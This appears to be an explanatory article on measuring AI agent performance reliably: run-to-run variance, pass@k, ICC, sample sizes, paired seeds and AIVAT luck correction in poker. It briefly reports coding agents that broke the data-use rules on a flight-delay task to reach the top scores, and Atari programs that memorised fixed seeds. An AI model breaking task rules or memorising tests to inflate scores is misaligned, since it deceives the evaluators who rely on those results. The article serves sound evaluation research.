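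In ARC-AGI-3 even the goal is hidden. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) argues that an agent wastes actions if it commits at once to its most likely guess about the goal, and does better to keep several possibilities open until it has enough evidence. Zhao and colleagues likewise note that a move can be worth making for what it reveals, even if it brings the player no closer to the exit. Their agent finished all 25 public games with 44% of the human action count, so hidden information doesn't prevent an agent that explores well from beating the human baseline overall.

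But a baseline set by lucky players can let a gambler outscore a careful explorer. Suppose the corridor also has a switch, two moves from the start, that lights up the exit. A careful player walks to the switch, returns and goes straight to the exit, which takes 14 actions every time. A gambler ignores the switch and averages 20. If at least two of the ten human players gamble and win, the launch baseline is 10. The careful player then scores (10/14)², or 51%, while the gambler averages 56% despite taking more actions on average. If most of the human players use the switch, the median baseline is 14, and the careful player scores 100% while the gambler averages 68%. On a level like this one, the April change therefore restores the reward for exploring as well as correcting for bad luck.

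An agent can fall short because it lacks skill or because it had no way to learn the facts it needed. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) measured both effects in a small simulated world where a coding agent has to work around hidden facts. A controller that knew those facts took 18.8 minutes per task. A controller that tracked the probability of each possibility took 27.9 minutes, and planning further ahead didn't reduce that time, because no available move revealed the remaining hidden facts. A controller that treated the likeliest possibility as certain kept repeating itself and took 238.8 minutes. A language model that reasoned about each choice took 32.2 minutes, which was 13.4 minutes slower than the controller with full knowledge, but better decisions could have saved only about 4.3 of those minutes.

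## How much do scores vary between identical runs, and how many runs are enough?

An agent can score differently in two runs with identical tasks, model, harness and settings. Most published agent scores come from a single run, so a reader comparing one agent's 31% with another's 33% needs to know how much scores vary between identical runs.

### Ten runs of the same agent

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between identical runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and change requests from public software projects. The agent edits the code, and automated tests check whether it has solved the task. The researchers tested Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B with further training for coding) and Mistral's larger Devstral-2. Each model worked in two harnesses, the minimal nano-agent and the fuller R2E-Gym,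 and at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. The researchers ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. For example, Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym averaged 23.9% at its usual temperature, but individual runs ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. The table gives each combination's average score and standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of one run from the average.

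| Model | Harness | Usual temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

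Results on single tasks vary far more than these totals. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in real business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another. Much of this variation cancels out over many tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five identical runs of a coding agent on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 of them every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16, yet its overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale.

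### Why temperature 0 does not help

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, and the temperature T determines how those scores become probabilities:

probability of a token ∝ exp(score / T)

Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the probabilities become 69% and 31%, and at 0.2 they become 88% and 12%. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so every run should produce the same text.

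In practice, runs still vary at temperature 0. In the KTH study, the standard deviation at temperature 0 was at least as large as at the usual temperature for every model and harness. One cause is rounding, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. For example, a computer that keeps three digits and adds 0.4 to 100 twice gets 100, because it rounds down each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Graphics processors split long sums into parts, and the order of addition can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is handling. An agent's tools can also respond differently or at a different speed from one run to the next.

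Once two runs differ by one token, the model is working from different text in each, so they drift further apart. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two attempts at the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their text. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median point of divergence was the 5th token at temperature 1 and the 56th at temperature 0.

Two attempts at the same task can end differently even at temperature 0. Qwen3-32B had to change how the web framework Django steps through pages of results, and both attempts began with the same 93 tokens. One then continued with a plan to "search for the Paginator class", the other with a plan to "check the Django source code". In the first attempt, the model looked only in the file where it expected the class to be, inserted its change in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched the whole folder and solved the task.

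Temperature 0 can also change the average score. It lowered DeepSWE-preview's average by 11 points in one harness and 15 in the other, so a tester who chose it for reproducibility would have measured a weaker agent with just as much noise.

### One success, any success or every success

Repeated runs make it possible to calculate three different success rates. pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, pass@k the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k the chance that all k succeed. If an agent solved a task in c of m runs, the estimates for that task are:

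pass@1 = c / m

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, and it is zero if b is larger than a. The benchmark's figure is the average over all tasks.

If an agent solves a task in eight of ten runs, its pass@1 on that task is 80%. There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten runs. Because two runs failed, every set of five includes at least one success, so pass@5 is 100%. Only 56 of the 252 sets consist entirely of successes, so pass^5 is 22%.

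For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, pass@1 was 34.4%, pass@5 was 52.9% and pass^5 was 15.5%. In a typical set of five attempts, the agent solved 15.5% of the tasks every time, 37.4% some of the time and 47.1% never. If its chance of success had been 34.4% on every task, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 only 0.5%. Most tasks were therefore much easier or much harder for this agent than its average score suggests.

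pass@1 answers the question of someone who will ask once and use the result. pass^k is for someone who needs the agent to work every time, such as a company that lets it handle refunds. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a drop on the customer-service benchmark τ-bench from 60% for one attempt to 25% for eight successes out of eight.

pass@k shows what an agent can achieve with retries, but a user benefits only if something can pick out the successful attempt. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, show how that can go wrong. Their coding agents had to improve a program that predicts flight delays. Keeping the best of three attempts that followed the rules reliably produced a better program than a single attempt. But 10 of 312 runs broke the rules on which data the program could use, and those ten included the seven highest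 scores. Anyone who had simply kept the highest-scoring of the 312 programs would have kept one that broke the rules.

### What the intraclass correlation measures

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, proposed reporting a figure that psychologists and medical researchers use to check their measurements, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = variance between tasks / (variance between tasks + variance within tasks)

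The variance between tasks is large when an agent finds some tasks much easier than others, and the variance within tasks is large when its results on the same task keep changing. An agent that always solves half the tasks and always fails the rest has an ICC of 1. If it has a 50% chance of solving each task, the ICC is 0, and you can't tell from one attempt which tasks suit the agent.

The researchers ran agents 64 times on each question they took from two benchmarks, GAIA and FRAMES. They used a set of 165 GAIA questions, which call for reasoning and tools and span three levels of difficulty. They also used 50 of the 824 questions in FRAMES, which requires an agent to combine facts from several documents. The table shows the results for two OpenAI models with web search.

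| Questions | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o ICC | GPT-5 accuracy | GPT-5 ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 (easiest) | 22.7% | 0.561 | 62.3% | 0.774 |
| GAIA level 2 | 23.2% | 0.662 | 54.2% | 0.745 |
| GAIA level 3 (hardest) | 6.6% | 0.304 | 44.2% | 0.629 |
| FRAMES | 63.5% | 0.735 | 77.3% | 0.496 |

On the hardest GAIA questions, 70% of the variance in GPT-4o's results came from differences between repeated trials of the same question. Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that single runs at this level are essentially unreliable and interpret GPT-5's higher coefficient as a sign that it is more consistent.

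A higher ICC doesn't necessarily mean that an agent's results are steadier. GPT-5's ICC on the level 3 questions was twice GPT-4o's, yet its results on the same question varied about twice as much. The variance within questions, calculated from the published figures, was about 0.094 for GPT-5 and 0.044 for GPT-4o. The ICC is a ratio, and GPT-4o's was low mainly because it failed nearly all the questions, so its scores differed little from one question to the next. The researchers recommend publishing the variance within tasks next to the ICC, and anyone who wants to know how steady an agent is should look at that variance first.

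### A game with two kinds of seed

In many games, the layout also changes from one run to the next. *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents* (Fernandes, Fehring and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in BabyAI, a grid world where the player sees only its surroundings and must carry out an instruction such as picking up an object. The study used five kinds of task and combined 20 seeds for the layout with six for the model's random choices, giving 120 attempts at each. Setting the model's seed reduced the variation in its output but couldn't remove it, again because of rounding and the way servers group requests.

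The researchers' agent succeeded in 65.5% of attempts with a prompt that explained the tasks (reported spread 3.8 points) and in 59.8% with a sparse prompt (spread 6.7 points). The 5.7-point gap is smaller than the second spread, so it is weak evidence that the fuller prompt helps. On the hardest kind of task, automatic rewriting of the prompts raised the success rate from 8.3% to as much as 72.5%, an improvement large enough to be convincing without more runs.

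### How many runs a comparison needs

The number of runs depends on how large a difference the tester wants to detect. Suppose the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, the median in the KTH study. When a tester compares single runs of two agents, the noise in both affects the difference:

standard deviation of the difference = √(1.5² + 1.5²) = 2.1 points

In a normal distribution, 95% of results lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the average, so two equally good agents will usually finish within 4.2 points of each other. Only a larger gap would be good evidence that one is better. An agent that really is 2 points better will still score lower in about one comparison in six.

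Averaging over n runs of each agent shrinks the noise. The number of runs required is:

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true gap. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% when the agents are equal. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. For a gap of 2 points:

n = 2 × (2.8 × 1.5 / 2)² = 8.8

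So the tester needs nine runs of each agent, or 18 in all. The number of runs needed falls with the square of the gap, so halving the gap to 1 point raises the number to 36 per agent, while a 5-point gap takes only two. The number also rises with the square of the standard deviation, so detecting a 2-point gap would take two runs per agent at the lowest standard deviation in the KTH study, 0.7 points, and 13 at the highest, 1.8.

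Nine runs is therefore not a general rule. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), eight models attempted a set of programming tasks three times each. Each model's total score had a standard deviation between 0.6 and 3.9 points, but the models' averages ranged from 12% to 36%, so only models with similar scores swapped places. The same two models came first and second in every round, and the same one came last.

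*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) found that about five runs were enough to compare set-ups of an agent on four scientific tasks. A single run was not enough, because in 42% of the set-ups the agent submitted an answer within the time limit on some runs but not others.

Comparing agents on a single task takes many more runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on their flight-delay task. The typical standard deviation between runs was larger than the gap between the best and worst combinations' averages. With only three runs each, the weaker of two combinations would have come out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that comparing the agents reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

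Research on agents that improve themselves has a similar problem, because both the improvement process and the final test vary between runs. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) collected the improvements reported in nine papers on such methods and found a median of 3.4 points. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, it would take 23 complete runs of each method to detect a gap of that size, and 181 to detect a gap of 1.2 points.

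### The uncertainty that more runs cannot remove

Nine runs on SWE-bench Verified can show which agent is better at those 500 tasks. Readers usually want to know which is better at fixing software, and for that purpose the 500 tasks are only a sample. Another 500 bugs of the same kind would have produced a different score. For an agent that scores 34.4% in one run, the standard error (the typical error of the estimate) is:

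√(0.344 × 0.656 / 500) = 2.1 points

The 2.1-point figure already includes the noise between runs. If that noise is 1.5 points, the part that comes from the choice of tasks is √(2.1² − 1.5²), which is also about 1.5 points. Averaging ten runs would reduce the total from 2.1 to 1.6 points, and even a thousand runs would leave it at 1.5.

Mustahsan and colleagues give the general formula for n tasks with T trials each:

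variance of the average score = variance between tasks / n + variance within tasks / (n × T)

Adding tasks reduces the error from differences between tasks as well as the error from variation between runs of the same task, whereas adding trials per task reduces only the latter. A tester who can run 400 attempts should therefore use as many different tasks as possible. If the variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs of the same task, 100 tasks with four trials each give a standard error 68% smaller than ten tasks with 40 trials each.

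GPT-5 had 44.2% accuracy on the hardest GAIA questions. There are only 26 of them, and even after 64 trials at each, the 95% range ran from 28.1% to 60.4%. A simpler formula in the same paper treats all 1,664 attempts as independent and would give a range of only about 2.4 points either way, which is far too narrow.

When two agents attempt the same tasks, part of the uncertainty in the difference between their scores cancels out. If the sample contains too many difficult bugs, both agents score lower, and the difference may hardly change. More of the uncertainty cancels when the agents find the same tasks difficult. Suppose the choice of tasks adds 1.5 points of uncertainty to each score. If the agents' success rates across tasks are unrelated, the difference has an uncertainty of 2.1 points, the same as if they had attempted separate sets of tasks. If those rates have a correlation of 0.8,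 the uncertainty falls to 0.9 points. Using the same tasks doesn't remove the noise between runs, but in games with random layouts, testers can cancel some of that noise too by giving both agents the same seeds.

McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend for such comparisons, looks only at the tasks on which two agents' results differ. If b is the number that only the first agent solved and c the number that only the second solved, the test statistic is:

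(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

The test statistic would exceed 3.84 less than 5% of the time if the agents were equally good. If one agent solves 11 of the 500 tasks that the other fails, and fails one that the other solves, it leads by ten tasks, or 2 points. The statistic is then 6.75, which is good evidence of a real difference. If those counts are 60 and 50, the lead is the same but the statistic is only 0.74. The second case is more realistic for the agents in the KTH study, because a standard deviation of 1.5 points implies that even two runs of the same agent differ in outcome on roughly 110 tasks.

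### What precision costs

Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, calculated a median price of $3.26 for one attempt at one SWE-bench Verified task. At that price, nine runs over all 500 tasks would cost about $14,700 per agent. Using fewer tasks doesn't make the comparison cheaper. With 50 tasks, each run costs a tenth as much, but the noise between runs is about three times as large, so detecting the same 2-point gap takes about ten times as many runs.

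ARC-AGI-3 is much more expensive to run. ARC Prize reported that a full run with GPT-6 Astra cost between $17,332 and $49,791, depending on the harness and the reasoning setting. The run that scored 62.7% cost $26,098, so nine like it would have cost about $235,000. ARC Prize's official testing policy is to use a single run and spend no more than $10,000 on it, a limit that all the published Astra runs exceeded.

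Some of the Astra results are hard to interpret for that reason. In the harness that kept only the model's own notes, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off and 17.5% at the low reasoning setting. A little reasoning may have made it worse, or one of the runs may have been unusual. A second run of each would have helped show which. The harness that preserved the model's reasoning was clearly better, because it scored at least 35 points higher at all six settings.

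Repeated testing is hardest for independent testers to afford. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the cost of testing nine models on nine agent benchmarks at about $40,000 for one run each and $320,000 for eight. Testers can save money by leaving out tasks that add little information. Researchers have cut the cost of benchmarks made up of plain questions by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking, but the factor is only 2 to 3.5 for agent benchmarks.

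That smaller saving comes from Ndzomga's method, which keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier attempts solved. Tasks that nearly all agents solve or nearly all fail do little to distinguish between them. Across several benchmarks, the method removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and largely preserved the agents' ranking. It was much less reliable at predicting their full scores, especially for agents with an unfamiliar harness. It is therefore better suited to ranking agents on a leaderboard than to supporting a claim that an agent has reached 80% of human performance, which requires an accurate score. A shorter benchmark still needs repeated runs, because the remaining tasks may be the ones on which a single agent's results vary most between runs.

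Other proposals from 2026 save money in different ways. *EarlyEval* (2026) stops an attempt partway through and predicts whether it would have succeeded. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) repeats a test only until the results are precise enough. Some methods use the results so far to choose the next task, but *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) warns that tasks chosen this way may no longer represent the whole benchmark, so the score needs a correction.

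Small benchmarks also need different error bars. If an agent solves all 20 tasks in a test, the usual formula for a 95% range, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 100% plus or minus zero, as if failure were impossible. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed results, gives the same range because every sample contains only successes. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared such methods in simulations and strongly advises against the bootstrap for tests with fewer than 100 tasks. For pass-or-fail results, he recommends the Wilson interval, which contains all the true success rates that could plausibly have produced the observed result. For 20 successes out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. His software reports no statistics for tests with fewer than 15 tasks.

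## How can luck be removed from a result?

Testers need fewer repeated runs if they remove some of the luck from each result. The simplest method is to give every contestant the same cards, layouts or random seeds and compare their scores. A more powerful method, developed for poker, is to estimate how much luck helped or hurt each player and subtract that amount from the player's score.

### The same seeds for everyone

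Suppose two agents play a game on the same seeds. On any one seed, the first agent's score differs from its own average by a, and the second agent's score differs from its average by b. The gap between the two scores is then off by a − b, and

(a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab

Averaging each term over all seeds gives the variance of the gap:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

The covariance of two agents' scores, Cov(A, B), is the average product of the scores' deviations from their means. It is zero if each agent gets its own seeds, and positive if they share seeds and tend to do well on the same ones. Sharing seeds then lowers the variance of the gap between their scores by twice the covariance. If each score has a standard deviation of 10 points and the correlation is 0.8, the covariance is 80 and the variance of the gap falls from 200 to 40, so the comparison needs a fifth as many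 runs for the same precision.

Pairing can save even more runs. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, compared government policies with and without a basic income in a simulated economy, using 22 shared seeds. The basic income lowered the Gini coefficient for wealth, a measure of inequality, by 0.039. When the runs were treated as unrelated, the 95% range went from a fall of 0.097 to a rise of 0.018, so the basic income might have had no effect. Pairing the same runs narrowed the range to a fall of between 0.027 and 0.052. Matching that precision without pairing would have taken about 20 times as many runs. Sharma also warns that pairing makes the estimate less precise if the paired results are negatively correlated, as they might be if one agent did best on open maps and the other on cramped ones.

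Giving two agents the same random seed doesn't guarantee them the same luck. Programs usually draw random numbers in order, so an agent that makes one extra move can use up a number and change every later event. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, avoids this by tying each random draw to a particular event. In a simulated back office with unreliable software tools, an agent's first attempt to look up a given order gets the same draw whatever the agent did before.

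Sakib calls the fraction of the variance in results that the environment's random events explain the "luck share". If the luck share is 50%, giving two runs the same events halves the variance of the difference between them. But ten runs that share one set of events estimate an agent's average score only as precisely as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent runs. To support a claim that an agent reaches 80% of human performance, testers therefore need many different seeds, even if people and the agent get the same ones.

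*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) uses a paired-seed test. The agent faces two doors, one of which hides a tiger. It hears the tiger on the left or the right, but the sound is misleading 15% of the time. The agent can open a door, gaining 10 points for the safe door or losing 100 for the tiger's door, or it can lose 1 point to listen again. The seed fixes the tiger's position and the errors in what the agent hears, and every agent gets the same list of seeds. Chattopadhayay and Halder planned to use 300 seeds with three runs on each, but the budget allowed only 40 seeds with one run on each.

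All the agents used OpenAI's older GPT-4o. One had a separate program that calculated the exact probability of each position, and it chose the right door on 38 of the 40 seeds. Two agents without that program each chose correctly on 32. Whether this difference is convincing depends on which seeds each agent got right. If the first agent succeeded on six seeds where another failed and never the reverse, McNemar's test gives a statistic of 4.17, just above the usual threshold of 3.84. If it succeeded on eight seeds where the other failed, and failed on two where the other succeeded, the totals would be the same but the statistic would be only 2.5.

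### Swapping cards and seats

Giving agents the same deal doesn't remove luck when they play against each other, because one of them holds the better cards. The usual solution is to play each deal twice, with the agents swapping seats and cards the second time. Suppose an agent is better than its opponent by s chips per hand, and the cards favour it by L chips in the first hand. It wins s + L chips in the first hand and s − L in the second, an average of s. A person would remember the cards the second time, so matches between people and poker programs have used two people in separate rooms, who play against the program from opposite sides of the same deals.

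*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used this duplicate format for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which each player combines two private cards with five shared ones. Ten language models each played all the others. Each of the 45 pairs played 10,000 deals twice, for a total of 900,000 hands. Within each block of 100 hands, a model could read the history of earlier hands and adapt to its opponent. Because hands within a block influence each other, the researchers calculated their 95% ranges by resampling whole blocks.

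Poker results are in big blinds per hundred hands, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came first with a gain of 47 (95% range 40 to 54), ahead of the company's o3 with 30 (22 to 38). Some neighbouring ranks remained uncertain even after 180,000 hands per model. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 gained 18 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 13, but their ranges overlap. Duplicate play can't remove all the luck, because two models that hold the same cards may bet differently and reach different situations.

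In games with more than two players, testers can rotate the seats. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames*, tested 12 combinations of model and harness in ten strategy board games, including Splendor and Carcassonne. In each game, every combination played 12 three-player matches, four in each seat. This prevented any combination from gaining by sitting in a good seat more often, but some could still have faced weaker opponents than others.

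To compare harnesses, Zhang and colleagues kept the opening setup, the seat and the opponents the same. In Splendor, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max outranked 33% of its opponents with one harness and 92% with another, and it did better with the second in all six matched setups. If the harnesses were equally good, the chance that all six setups would favor the same one would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 3.1%. But the researchers made four such comparisons, and correcting for that raises the figure to 12.5%. They regard the result as a reason to repeat the test.

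Balancing the sides is harder when the map is partly hidden. In *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), two language models each try to destroy the other's base on a 13 by 7 grid, and each sees only the area around its own units and buildings. The two halves of the map mirror each other, and the program picks the first player at random. Every match uses a new map so that models can't memorise a good opening.

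The player who moved first won 24 of 53 decided matches. Ricci found no sign of a first-player advantage, but with so few matches, the result is compatible with a true win rate between 33% and 59%. The 54 matches didn't systematically repeat pairings with the sides swapped, and some models faced stronger opponents than others. Ricci therefore treats the ranking as preliminary and recommends at least 20 side-swapped matches per pairing. Mirrored maps don't remove scouting luck, because one player may send its first scout straight to the enemy base by chance.

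### How AIVAT subtracts luck

AIVAT, the action-informed value assessment tool, corrects each hand separately. Neil Burch and colleagues introduced it in *AIVAT* (2016). Before looking at any results, the tester sets a value for every possible position, meaning the number of chips a player can expect to win from there. When a card comes, the tester compares the value of the new position with the average value over all the cards that could have come. The difference is the luck of that card. The tester adds up the luck in the hand and subtracts it from the result:

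adjusted result = chips won − sum of (value after the event − average value over all possible events)

Suppose an agent draws one of four cards, one of which is an ace. It wins 5 chips if it draws the ace and loses 1 if it doesn't. Its true average is 0.25 × 5 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.5 chips per hand.

The tester doesn't know this and guesses that an ace is worth 6 chips and any other card −2. These values average 0.25 × 6 − 0.75 × 2 = 0, so drawing the ace counts as 6 chips of good luck and any other card as 2 chips of bad luck. The adjusted result is 5 − 6 = −1 with the ace and −1 + 2 = +1 without it. The table compares this guess with a much worse one, which makes an ace worth −2 and any other card +2, and with the exact values.

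| | Chance | Chips won | Adjusted with rough values | Adjusted with bad values | Adjusted with exact values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ace | 25% | +5 | −1 | +8 | +0.5 |
| Other card | 75% | −1 | +1 | −2 | +0.5 |
| Average | | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Standard deviation | | 2.6 | 0.9 | 4.3 | 0 |

The luck term measures how far each value lies from the average of all the values, and those distances cancel to zero whatever the values are. The average result is therefore right in every column, and poor values can only make the results noisier. The rough values cut the standard deviation to a third, so the tester needs a ninth as many hands for the same precision.

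Wrong probabilities, however, do bias the result. If the tester used the rough values but believed that half the cards were aces, they would calculate an average value of 2. The adjusted results would then be +1 with the ace and +3 without it, for an average of 2.5 chips instead of 0.5.

Good poker players also make some choices at random, for example by bluffing with a weak hand one time in three. A bluff against a strong hand is bad luck too, and AIVAT can correct for it if the tester knows how likely the player was to bluff. AIVAT can also average the result over all the private cards that the player might have played the same way.

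A language model's probability of choosing each action is usually unknown. The tester sees that the model raised, but not how often it would have raised in the same situation. Chattopadhayay and Halder's protocol estimates such probabilities from 32 separate answers per situation, which would take a lot of computation at every decision in thousands of hands. Estimated probabilities could also bias the adjusted result.

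Correcting only for the cards helps less than also using the players' probabilities. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) reports that MIVAT, an earlier method that corrects only for the cards, lowered the standard deviation in two-player no-limit poker by up to about 23%, so about 40% fewer hands are needed. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that AIVAT lowered it by 68% in a million games that a poker program played against itself, so about 90% fewer are needed. The two tests used different programs and different position values, so only part of the gap comes from knowing the players' probabilities.

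### What the corrections change in practice

In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had each language model play 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, a superhuman poker program. Because they know the probabilities behind the program's random choices, they could correct the results for luck in those choices as well as in the cards. They did not correct for luck in the model's choices.

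The correction can turn a win into a loss. At its highest reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 finished 29.05 big blinds per hundred hands ahead. Averaging over the cards that GTO Wizard AI might have held reduced this gain to 5.52. The model's luck with the cards was worth 9.59, and its luck with the program's random choices another 13.77:

5.52 − 9.59 − 13.77 = −17.84

Claude Opus 4.6 also finished ahead in chips, by 20.9, but its adjusted score was −20.4. Someone who looked only at the chips would have concluded that both models could beat a superhuman program.

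GPT-5.3 did best, with −16 ± 3.0, while always folding would have scored −64.6. The 3.0 is one standard error, so the 95% range runs from about −22 to −10, and the model was clearly losing. Its first place is much less certain, because its lead over Claude Opus 4.6 (−20.4 ± 8.6) is 4.3, with a standard error of 5.3. The published margin for Claude Opus 4.6 and most other models is 1.96 standard errors, which makes GPT-5.3's result look more precise by comparison than it is.

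Provost and colleagues write that AIVAT gives the same certainty with a tenth of the hands, a figure from the 2016 paper. The saving on their platform is probably larger. *PokerSkill* (2026) puts it at about 30-fold, so 5,000 corrected hands are as informative as 150,000 uncorrected ones. Playing the 150,000 hands would cost $10,500 to $45,000 per model. In *AV-AIVAT*, Li, Chen and Huang (2026) found a median 54-fold reduction in variance across 15 language-model agents and 71,439 hands.

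A rough comparison with Game Arena also shows how AIVAT can reduce the number of hands needed. GPT-5.2's range in Game Arena implies a standard error of about 3.6 big blinds per hundred hands after 180,000 hands. With AIVAT, GPT-5.3's standard error against GTO Wizard AI was 3.0 after 5,000 hands. The opponents and the amounts of money on the table differed, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the correction. Game Arena couldn't have used the full method, because both players were language models whose probabilities of choosing each action were unknown, but it could have corrected for the luck of the cards.

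In a 10,000-hand experiment, the poker program Pluribus played against five human professionals at a time and lost chips overall. Kim and Sandholm recount that AIVAT nevertheless showed Pluribus to be the stronger player.

Such a verdict is unreliable if the tester chooses the position values after seeing the results. Kim and Sandholm demonstrated this with the same hands. After they tuned the values to make the adjusted results as steady as possible, all 14 players appeared to win more than 200 big blinds per hundred hands, which is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss. They could also tune the values to produce overwhelming statistical evidence that a player had won, or that the same player had lost. The proof that bad values do no harm applies only if the values don't depend on the hands they correct.

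Li and colleagues relax this rule by letting the values improve during a match, but each hand's correction still uses only what the program learned from earlier hands. They combine this method with a confidence range that remains valid even if the tester checks it after every hand. In simulations where there was no difference, repeatedly checking an ordinary range and stopping at the first favourable result produced a false winner 61% of the time.

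### Scoring decisions instead of results

Another approach is to ignore the result and ask how good each decision was, given what the player knew at the time:

loss from a decision = best expected result available − expected result of the chosen action

In the tiger test, the two weaker agents always opened a door after the first sound. That sound is right 85% of the time, so the expected result is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100, or −6.5 points. Listening again takes 1 point off the score, but if the second sound agrees with the first, the expected result of opening the door rises to +6.7. Opening at once is therefore a bad decision, even though it usually succeeds.

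The agents' measured average was −12, because the first sound misled them on eight of the 40 seeds instead of the expected six. The 95% range ran from −26 to +2, so the results alone couldn't rule out a profitable strategy. Scoring the decisions instead of the outcomes removes this luck and gives exactly −6.5 on every seed.

Backgammon analysis programs already score each move by estimating how much worse it was than the best one, regardless of the dice rolls that followed. They can grade people and programs in the same way. In the poker matches with human players, AIVAT corrected the players' winnings for luck but didn't grade individual decisions.

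Hidden information makes grading harder, because the tester has to know the best decision someone could make with only the player's knowledge. Deb and Krishnan's stock-management program approximates that decision and could serve as a reference. With human players, the tester would also have to decide whether that knowledge includes a clue that was on the screen but that the player overlooked or forgot.

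The best decision can also depend on the opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock loses nothing on average against an opponent who chooses at random, so no single choice counts as a mistake. A human opponent would soon notice and choose paper. Provost and colleagues point out that their benchmark doesn't penalize this kind of predictability either, because GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents. They suspect that language models, which vary their play too little, would do worse against an opponent that adapted.

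### New games and memorised seeds

AIVAT works in poker because the deck gives exact probabilities and decades of research have produced good estimates of what each position is worth. A new exploration game such as those in ARC-AGI-3 has neither. Its designer chose one layout, so there are no known probabilities for where else the exit could have been, and nobody has worked out how many more actions each position should require. If the designer drew the layout at random, some correction would be possible. In the corridor with the hidden exit, AIVAT could adjust both the lucky 10 actions and the unlucky 30 to 20.

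Paired seeds need no probabilities or values, but an agent can memorise a fixed set of seeds. Researchers who tested AI on Atari games in the 2010s had this problem because their emulator contained no randomness, so the same key presses always produced the same game. A program could get a high score by memorising a long series of key presses, without using the screen. The DQN tests began each game with a random number of idle moves, which varied the start but left everything after it predictable.

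In 2018, Marlos Machado and colleagues recommended a stronger remedy called sticky actions. At every step, the emulator has a 25% chance of repeating the previous key instead of accepting the new one. If a memorised series changes key 20 times, the chance that every change happens on time is 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. A program that responds to the screen can adjust to the delay.

Sticky actions add luck to every run, so testers need more runs to average it out. They would also be a poor fit for ARC-AGI-3, because an accidental repeat would use up one of the player's actions, and people would need the same faulty controls for the comparison to be fair. Drawing new seeds for each round of testing avoids both problems. If everyone in a round gets the same new seeds, their results can still be paired, and nobody can have memorised the layouts.

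## Which people does "human level" stand for?

Testers can remove most of the luck from their results and still compare an AI system with an unsuitable group of people. ARC Prize has reported human scores of 98% or 100% for all three of its benchmarks, but those scores represent very different achievements.

### The human scores on the ARC benchmarks

In each ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, the test taker sees a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The "human panel" score of 98% for ARC-AGI-1 came from one person, the better of the two who tried all 100 of the original private tasks. The other solved 97, and together they solved all 100.

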